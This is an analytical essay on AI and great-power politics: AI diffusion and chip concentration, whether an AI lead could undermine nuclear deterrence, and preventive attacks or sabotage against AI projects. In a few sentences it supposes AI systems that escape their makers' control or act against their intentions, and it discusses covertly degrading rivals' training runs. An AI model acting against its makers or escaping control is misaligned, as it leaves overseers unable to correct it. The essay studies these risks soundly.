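AI may be especially easy to copy. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, by itself helped others build similar systems. A company that sells access to its AI also lets foreign developers train their own models on its output. Robots and chips are harder to copy, but a buyer can take them apart to learn how they work.

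The leader's own companies would do much to spread its technology abroad. AI can do mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI teaching German workers to build better robots in German factories. Both the American and German companies would profit, but Germany would also learn how to make the robots. To keep the American share of world output growing, Washington would have to block many such sales, even though they made Americans richer.

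He can imagine two groups making that effort. One is a small faction that has seized the American government and uses obedient AI to run it. The other, which he thinks more likely, is a bloc of the United States and its allies that wants to leave authoritarian countries behind. Export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including a foreign government, give a rough measure of how fast AI spreads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago the best public closed model reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Ergo's gap was larger even though the leading closed models were also American, which shows that these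 figures partly depend on what companies choose to publish.

The average gap has been about this size for more than a year. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists estimates of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more for military power. In October 2026, Barry tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and estimated a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

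Public scores may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds open models four to six months behind when the questions are public, but eight to ten months behind when they are private. Companies also have unreleased models, so the leader may be further ahead than any public comparison shows.

Anthropic tried to hold back an ability by giving its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders at first, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. About five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Zhipu's model had strong abilities of the same kind and few effective safeguards. Restricting access to one model had not stopped another company from building its own. The delay of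 a few months was still useful, because defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

How much a delay is worth to a whole economy depends on how fast the leader is growing. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader but stays a fixed number of months behind:

| Time for output to double | Leader's size relative to a follower 3 months behind | Relative to a follower 7 months behind |
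|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 2 | 5 |
| 1 month | 8 | 128 |

Davidson guesses that soon after AGI, the stock of machines and buildings could double about once a year. At that rate, a three-month lead would make the leader's economy only about a fifth larger. If output doubled every month, the same lead would make it eight times as large. The short gaps of 2026 are good evidence that AI spreads quickly, but they don't guarantee that followers could keep up in a much faster economy.

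Follower economies would keep up more easily if copying sped up too. A follower with capable AI could use it to reverse-engineer the leader's products, which human engineers would otherwise have to do at their usual pace. Followers' ability to keep up therefore depends on whether the leader sells its best AI abroad and how good the alternatives are.

Hardware is the other problem for followers. A country that has copied a model still needs chips to run it, and the number of chips limits how many AI workers it can have. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. They also report that new capacity doubles every nine months. If each country's total grew at that pace, China would need about two years to reach the present American level of computing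 capacity, compared with three months for models.

This makes hardware the more promising place to block diffusion, but some still gets through. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference could be smuggled chips. Even with any smuggled chips included, China had only a small share of the total.

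### Who would be next, and who would own the sun

Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of world output and 51 of them trade only with one another, those 51 can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might refuse to join the 51.

He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. The second point is stronger. In his list of allies, the United States has 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percent. Once the bloc had left everyone else behind, America would need only a slightly larger share to outgrow its partners. Allies who foresee this have a reason to want American technology on their own soil before they agree to exclude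 anyone.

A leading country could also claim resources in space that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured the rest could have a far larger economy than any on earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources in space. Other countries might anticipate this and insist on their share. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty also forbids states to appropriate territory in space, so claiming these resources would be harder to describe as peaceful growth within existing rules.

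Space could let a leading economy keep its advantage even if every country took only a share proportional to its output. Technology may eventually approach its physical limits, and followers would then catch up because the leader would have nothing new to discover. But if the leader had already taken 90 percent of the solar system while it had 90 percent of world output, matching its technology would not be enough for followers to match its output.

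### The 1990s again, or the Cold War

Pavel and colleagues, writing for the American research organisation RAND, describe eight possible futures after AGI. They chose these futures for their large consequences, not as predictions. Two of them show how much depends on whether AGI development is centralised.

In "The New '90s", American companies develop AGI while working closely with their government, and the government restricts who can have it. Other countries are more than a year behind in creating AGI and several years behind in using it. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China build roughly equal systems even though each tries to hold the other back. AGI remains so expensive that few others can compete, and America loses its clear economic and military edge.

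The evidence from 2026 is mixed. A gap of a few months between models looks like "Cold War 2", while a sevenfold lead in computing capacity looks more like "The New '90s". Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether a fast follower could get most of AI's benefits or whether a chip shortage would prevent it. Their scenario of American dominance also assumes that the United States needs the rest of the world much less than it does now. Davidson's discussion of supply chains gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

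American policy does not fit "The New '90s" very well either. The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrial countries pulled away from the others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, discusses whether AI will cause another. The paper treats AI's future effects as uncertain and compares countries by their current investment, performance and adoption. These figures can show which country is ahead, but not whether being ahead would help it pull further ahead.

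The paper also describes a policy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". This could make other countries dependent on American companies and earn those companies a lot of money, but it is nearly the opposite of what Davidson thinks a country must do to outgrow the world. The first divergence is also a reason for caution here, since it left a group of industrial countries ahead, not just Britain.

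### Larger than Britain's lead or America's

If Davidson's argument worked, the gap would be larger than any the modern world has seen:

| Leader | Share of world output | Output relative to everyone else combined |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1900 | 8% | 0.09 |
| United States, late 1940s | Nearly 50% | Nearly 1 |
| United States, now | 25% | 0.33 |
| After a British-style rise from 25% | 73% | 2.7 |
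| After outgrowing the world | 99% | 99 |

Britain led because it industrialised first, but industrialisation spread. British law restricted the export of textile machinery until 1843, yet the United States had caught up by the early 1870s. Wartime damage elsewhere inflated America's share of world output after 1945, and that share fell as other countries rebuilt. An AI lead would be more like Britain's because it would rest on knowledge that others wanted to copy, though the leader might grow fast enough to stay ahead of the countries copying it.

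The Soviet Union kept up militarily with the United States, which had a much larger economy, by spending heavily on defence. A rival would find this much harder against a leader with 70 percent of world output. If the leader spent 3 percent of its output on its armed forces, a rival with 10 percent of world output would have to spend 21 percent of its own to match that spending. Against a leader with 90 percent, a rival with 5 percent would have to spend 54 percent. But North Korea maintains a nuclear arsenal on a tiny economy, so a state that gave up on matching the leader's forces might still be able to deter it.

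## Whether an AI lead could cancel nuclear deterrence

A small, poor state can deter a much richer one only while some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Monteiro did not have AI in mind, but his definitions imply that a state leading in AI is at most a unipole while other nuclear states can retaliate, even if it produces most of the world's output. If AI took away their ability to retaliate, those states would all be minor powers, and the system would approach hegemony, which his theory does not cover.

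An AI lead might cancel the nuclear deterrents of other states one at a time. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count about 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide, and Russia and the United States own most of them. A leading state that could destroy North Korea's small arsenal might still be unable to disarm Russia.

### Dominance with and without disarmament

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two advantages that advanced AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it project power widely and subdue its enemies while their nuclear deterrents still worked. This might come from better drones, or from a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leader's will. They think superintelligence, meaning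 AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might give its sole owner an advantage as overwhelming as the one the Conquistadors had over the Aztecs.

In Monteiro's terms, subnuclear dominance would be an extreme form of unipolarity, and a strategic monopoly would be close to hegemony. The boundary between the two is blurry because some "subnuclear" weapons would be very dangerous to use against a nuclear state. If a cyberattack wrecked Russia's power grid but left its missiles working, the Russian government would have the means and a strong motive to retaliate.

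In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares a conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which depends on size and strength. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. An AI leader might therefore take some marginal territory from a nuclear state, but it could not safely march on the capital.

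### Three ways to take away a deterrent

In a March 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways an AI lead might cancel nuclear deterrence.

The most direct way to cancel nuclear deterrence is to find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that hide under netting and in tunnels. The United States probably collects more data on these trucks than its analysts can study, so AI could greatly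 shrink the area an attacker has to search. But a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be a disaster.

An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly help through cyberattacks, though the effect is very hard to assess. But the American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. Cutting communications might therefore delay retaliation without preventing it.

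The third route is a missile defence good enough to stop whatever the other side launches. It would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from cheap decoys, and hit every warhead in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

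### How close to perfect a strike must be

Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, and the outcomes are independent. On average, two warheads survive. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one.

Missile defences would improve these odds a great deal, because they would only have to deal with the survivors. The last column shows the effect of defences that stop nine out of ten:

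| Warheads | Average number that survive the strike | Chance that none survives | Chance that none gets through the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.2 | 83% | 98% |
| 200 | 2 | 13% | 82% |
| 620 | 6 | 0.2% | 54% |

Even a mediocre defence could therefore be valuable to a state that planned to strike first, but a larger arsenal offsets much of the gain. The arsenal in the last row is about the size of China's in 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026).

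The outcomes would not be independent. Many warheads share a submarine, and one flaw in the attacker's software could let all of them survive. In the extreme case, all 200 warheads survive or none does. The attacker then has a 99 percent chance of complete success and a 1 percent chance of facing the whole arsenal. These odds look much better than the 13 percent chance of success if the outcomes were independent, but the attacker would be risking its cities on the accuracy of a single estimate.

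### Why Fearon expects deterrence to hold

Fearon doubts that anyone could make such an estimate reliably, even with superintelligence. A disarming strike has to work the first time, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned. AI could run better simulations, but they would still depend on guesses about how the enemy's forces would behave.

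A country can test some parts of a strike in advance. Its navy can practise following foreign submarines every day, and Winter-Levy notes that the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet ones at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. But the other side could save its best decoys and hiding places for a crisis, so success in peacetime would not guarantee success in a war.

Fearon also emphasises how much a defender can do without advanced AI of its own. It can disperse its weapons and move them at random, and even a superintelligence could not predict those movements without information it has no way to get. It can isolate its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could deliver weapons by sea or smuggle them into the enemy's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because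 it worries about American missile defence.

His last main point is that new technology takes time to build and use. An AI might design an excellent weapon in a day, but a country would still need factories to make it and armed forces that knew how to use it. Providing both would involve thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, and other states could respond in the meantime.

This argument is weaker if AI and robots do most of the work. In Davidson's scenario of explosive growth, machines would build the factories too, so there would be fewer people to coordinate and less delay. The decision to attack might still be slow. Horowitz (2026) notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. If they keep to this, a president would still have to decide whether to trust an AI that had located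 every Chinese missile, and Lalwani doubts that a president would accept its answer without question.

### Whether better sensors would be enough

In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist makes the more technical argument that a military cannot rely on more data and faster computers to reveal everything in a war. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

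The data may be wrong because sensors fail and enemies plant false information, so an analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore. The analyst can't settle which theory is right by collecting more data of doubtful quality.

The other comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. If each of 30 objects could be either a missile launcher or a decoy, there are more than a billion possible combinations. With 60 objects, there are more than a billion billion. An attacker that can identify each object separately doesn't need to consider all of these. But if it can identify them only by checking which combinations fit thousands of uncertain reports, the work may grow too fast for any computer to keep up.

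Lin points out that this result holds only for the worst cases. Real situations may be easier, and approximate answers often take far less computing. Winter-Levy is also unsure he would go as far as Geist. So complexity theory doesn't show that China's actual missiles are safe from AI. But an approximate answer is less useful against a nuclear arsenal than in most of warfare, because finding 99 percent of the weapons can still leave enough to destroy several cities.

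Geist's point about deception seems stronger. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that makes it easier to mislead an enemy. The defender has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test its tricks on them, while the attacker has to guess what those tricks will be.

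### A cheaper or faster attack

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the main obstacles to a disarming strike have been financial. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), he argues that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford huge numbers of surveillance satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors, while a rival without comparable AI would still pay the old prices for its missiles.

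He illustrates this with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. At those prices, the defence loses the race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, the defence would win easily. But the tenfold cut he predicts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

Pimpale's evidence for large savings comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, their total costs would fall by a factor of about two or three. The rest of a tenfold cut would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. He thinks this is possible because the price of many components mostly reflects design and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may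 cost only a few thousand.

A leader might not need such large savings if it had already outgrown its rivals. With ten times a rival's output, it could spend $10 on defence for every $1 the rival spent on missiles, without devoting a larger share of its economy than the rival did. This is probably the most plausible way for an economic lead to become a nuclear one, though the rival could still look for ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles.

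Winter-Levy says the danger also depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. They would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have some time to respond, but they might not notice if the leader suddenly got much better at analysing data it already collected. A state could then become vulnerable without knowing that it needed to move or hide its weapons.

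Superintelligence might also find a method nobody has thought of. Fearon replies that we can't usefully discuss policy if we may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in that case. Fearon's approach is a sensible way to decide what to plan for, but it isn't evidence that no such method exists. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in capability and undermined nuclear retaliation. If capability improved gradually, other states could keep up.

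### When doubt is enough

A country leading in AI might gain a lot even if it could not destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Many academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal would be almost pointless, because the other 10 percent could still devastate the United States. The "damage limitation" school, which has long influenced American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If a rival believes the United States could limit the damage, American threats become more credible.

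Fearon thinks a modest improvement in the odds would rarely tempt a leader to launch a planned attack. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first. States that lose confidence in their deterrents may also make accidents more likely, for example by having their missile trucks drive faster or by giving junior officers authority to launch weapons in case an attack cuts communications.

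This complicates the inference from Monteiro's definitions, because whether the system approaches hegemony depends on what governments believe as well as on what the weapons can do. A state that wrongly believes its weapons would not survive an attack may accommodate the leader as a minor power would. A leader that is able to disarm its rivals but is not sure of it may keep treating them as major powers.

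### The American first strike of 2006

This debate predates AI. In March 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear arsenals of Russia or China in a first strike. American missiles had become more accurate while Russia's forces decayed. Russian missile submarines had made about 60 patrols in 1990 but only about two a year since 2000, and Russia's warning radars had a large gap in coverage towards the Pacific.

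Lieber and Press ran a computer model of a surprise American attack on Russia and found that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held even if American weapons were only 70 percent reliable. They thought China was an easier target because its 18 intercontinental missiles were kept unfuelled, with their warheads in storage. They expected the United States to remain able to disarm China for at least a decade, though they warned that no real attack would be guaranteed to work.

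The Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II* reported that the article caused alarm in Moscow, although Russian experts conceded that there was some truth in it. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, describes Russian commentators who found the article's logic flawed and its publication irresponsible. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, objected that the article relied on questionable assumptions about their condition, according to CISAC (2006), the Stanford research centre where he worked. Nobody can say for certain who was right, because only a nuclear war could have tested the claim conclusively.

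If the United States did have this advantage, it got little visible benefit from it. It did not attack, and the advantage did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014 or China from building its artificial islands. American leaders may have doubted that a strike would work, or thought that no dispute was worth even a small risk of losing a city. A similar AI-enabled advantage might also fall well short of hegemony if the country that held it was unwilling to act on it.

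China eventually responded by expanding its nuclear arsenal. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, reports that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. By January 2026, China had loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos, according to Defence Industry Europe. Zhang argues that Chinese leaders have always sized the force based on which country they considered their main adversary, so the growth probably reflects China's wider rivalry with the United States as well as fear of a first strike.

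This supports Fearon's view that a threatened state will protect its deterrent, but also shows how long that can take. More than half of China's current arsenal dates from after 2019, at least thirteen years after Lieber and Press thought China's deterrent was vulnerable. A state facing a rival's rapidly growing AI lead might have much less time.

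## What would push other states to resist an AI leader

Wohlforth's argument for peace starts from a leader that is already too strong to challenge. A state whose lead came from AI would first have to become that strong. Until then, its rivals could still hurt it, but they might expect to lose that ability soon. So even if an established AI superpower kept the peace among strong states, the years before it was established could be dangerous.

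### A preventive war with the roles reversed

In Monteiro's theory, the unipole attacks a weak state before that state can arm. In an AI race, the leader would gain strength instead, and a declining rival would have to decide whether to attack while it still could.

An AI lead might last a very long time, so the two-period example of preventive war should give more weight to the second period. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in the first period and 10 in the second. The rival has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.1 chance after the leader has pulled ahead, and each side loses 0.1 in any war.

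- If the rival attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 11 − 0.1 = 6.5.
- If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize, or 1, in the first period. In the second, the leader could expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 = 8.9 from a war and will not settle for less. That leaves 1.1 for the rival, for a total of 2.1.

The rival therefore attacks. If the second period were worth only 1, attacking would yield 1.1 and waiting could yield up to 1.2, so the rival would wait. The leader can offer a generous deal today, but that is worth little to a rival that expects to be at the leader's mercy for decades.

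If the leader could retaliate with nuclear weapons and the rival would lose 5, attacking yields only 1.6, so waiting becomes the better choice. Waiting looks better still if the rival expects its own nuclear weapons to keep working, because the leader would then lose 5 in a later war too. The leader could expect only 4 from that war, so the rival could hope for as much as 6 of the later prize. A rival that expected AI to cancel its deterrent would gain much less by waiting. Fearon's reasons for thinking that deterrence will hold are reassuring here only if governments believe them.

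Attacks short of war are also much less risky. A cyberattack that set a project back by a few months would probably not provoke nuclear retaliation, though it would gain the attacker only those few months.

### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into such wars. They take the political question on its own and assume that rapid progress continues. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an AI newsletter, quotes the four variables in the version that RAND published later. Applied to AGI, they work roughly like this:

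| Variable | Raises the risk | Lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AGI quickly brings a large and lasting advantage | AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Development depends on a few vital data centres | Data centres are dispersed, hardened and duplicated |
| Cost of an attack | Leaders think they can avoid a general war | Leaders expect severe retaliation |
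| Expected conflict later | The rival seems bound to attack or make extreme demands | The rival seems tolerable even if it gets stronger |

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. For the risk to become serious, leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, that the first state to get there will stay ahead, and that force can stop it without a general war. If leaders had an even chance of holding each belief, and the beliefs were independent, they would hold all four about 6 percent of the time. But the beliefs are probably not independent, since a president who expects explosive growth is also likely to expect rapid change and a lasting lead.

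Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In that case the AI leader would be the attacker, as in Monteiro's theory. One possible reason is that the leader could attack with its new capabilities, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have only its existing ones. Some American analysts are already thinking about intervention. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI.

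Clark points out that telling governments how powerful AI may become could make those that believe it more willing to attack, even though telling them seems like an obvious duty.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals will sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance, and they want the expectation of sabotage to preserve stability by deterring such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Other states have reason to act because they would be at the mercy of a leader that controlled a very powerful AI, and everyone would be in danger if the leader lost control of it. Rivals could secretly degrade a training run, launch a cyberattack, or bomb the data centres.

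To keep mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends more transparency about data centres, AI facilities built far from cities, and clear escalation ladders that tell each side what response to expect. Burdette and Demelash's framework points towards making data centres harder to destroy, which would discourage attacks but also weaken the threat that MAIM relies on.

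Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, has several objections, some of which he first made with two colleagues. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious threshold at which to attack, and doubts that intelligence about the other side's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

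He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither had much to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

The objection about targets is strongest against attempts to stop a whole country's AI industry, since ruining one training run might take only a well-placed insider or malicious software. But the lack of a clear threshold for attacking is a problem for small attacks as well as large ones. Model scores rise a little every few months, and companies keep their best systems private, so a government would struggle to tell which model it had to stop.

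Sabotage might also become harder. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI makes projects very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, a rival can threaten them only with missiles, a situation that would be dangerously unstable.

Iran has already attacked data centres, striking Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI, so this was not the kind of attack Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. But it suggests that data centres a leader builds abroad are easier for its enemies to hit than those at home.

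### What governments think is happening

Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, argues that stability depends less on how fast AGI is coming than on what decision-makers believe about it. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he says an AI race will lead to war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence fails. Most discussion of AI and war concentrates on the motive, but Mueller focuses on deterrence. He thinks it usually works, since wars between states are rare even though hostility between them is common.

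He is more worried about small attacks. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a state might expect to hide a cyberattack or sabotage. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who doesn't expect to be caught. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry may not help much either. A state that is behind in the race has a smaller industry to lose, and might willingly sacrifice it to cripple the leader's.

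Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI could do. He admits that the American government has limited influence over how AGI is promoted, because companies and individuals have strong incentives to make large claims that attract investment.

In the same volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed makes the problem worse. Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail.

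Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why governments could badly misjudge each other's AI. Officials can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure AI capabilities, so two governments could each conclude that it would win a war. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already compromised its computers.

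The three risks in the paper's title are being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI. Loss of control is new to balance-of-power theory. A state that trusts the leader's intentions normally has little reason to resist. But if it thought the leader was about to lose control of its AI, it would fear even a friendly leader, and a promise of good treatment would not reassure it.

Governments can also misread ordinary military moves. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

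### Games and mathematical models

In the board game Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams that represent governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Players risk nothing by starting a pretend war, so the game is poor evidence of how often real governments would attack, though it is better evidence that people playing the losing side think of attacking.

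Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory instead. He begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow most if the two countries cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. These payoffs, which are illustrative and not Root's, have that structure. The American payoff comes first:

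| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the competition worse. This is surprising for repeated rounds, which often help players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Perhaps a player who falls behind early in an AI race may be unable to punish anyone later.

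Finally, he adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse or AI that acts against its makers' intentions, and finds that these could make cooperation possible. In the table above, suppose both countries lose 2 whenever either one chooses sabotage. If China cooperates, the United States now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by sabotaging. But if China sabotages, the United States still does better by sabotaging too (0 instead of −1), so each country will cooperate only if it trusts the other to do the same.

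Other models also depend on how large the shared danger is. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* weighs that danger against the advantage of reaching AGI first. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose whether to race or pause. A state that is ahead can risk a pause, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners. One outcome is a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser remains safe. A government's willingness to accept another country's leadership would depend heavily on how bad it expects a safe loss to be.

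*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model of a nuclear standoff, an attacker has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons and suffers damage *D* if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of preparing the attack, a first strike is worth making only if success is worth more than (1 − π)*D*/π. With π at 0.5, success must be worth more than *D*, and with π at 0.1, more than nine times *D*. For an AGI race, the paper instead assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate, so neither side has a reason to hesitate. But this result depends almost entirely on that assumption, and if Fearon is right, the loser would still have its nuclear weapons.

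### Resistance without war

States have many ways to resist an AI leader besides attacking it. The theories of balancing predict different ones, and the evidence for most of them is mixed:

| Form of resistance | Theory that predicts it | Evidence in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash AI programme | Internal balancing | Limited in China |
| Larger nuclear forces | Nuclear security | Strong, but AI is probably not the main cause |
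| Pooled computing and alliances | External balancing | Weak, and the United States has most of the capacity |
| Trade denial | Soft balancing | China restricted rare-earth exports |
| Espionage | Prebalancing | Likely, but hard to measure |

A crash programme is the most direct response, and China would be the obvious country to start one. Yet Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. CNAS says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. The louder calls for a crash programme have come from the United States, even though it is ahead. In 2024 a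 commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

China has greatly expanded its nuclear arsenal. This would make sense if China expected AI to make its weapons easier to find, but the expansion began years before governments took AGI seriously. Concern about AI might still lead China to continue the expansion, even if it started for other reasons.

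Monteiro expects major powers to balance against the unipole if it tries to block their economic growth. American controls on AI chips could come to look like such an attempt if AI becomes the main source of growth. CNAS wants Washington to keep American technology from helping China's AI development. This policy may slow China down, but it could also give China the motive to balance that Monteiro describes.

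A coalition could pool its computing capacity, but it would fall far short of the United States, which has received so much of the new capacity since 2022 that all other countries together have only about two-fifths as much. This fits Wohlforth's view that once a leader passes the threshold, a counterweight is too hard to build. Still, a coalition could train useful models without equaling the leader, and countries with vital suppliers, such as the Netherlands with ASML, could have more influence than their computing capacity suggests. Walt's theory implies that friendly countries would use this leverage only if they came to see the United States as a threat.

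China's limits on rare-earth exports in 2025 showed that trade denial can work. China was responding to American tariffs, not an AI lead, but it could use the same restrictions against American chip and robot factories. This leverage would be greatest early on, before the leader learned to make the goods it had been importing.

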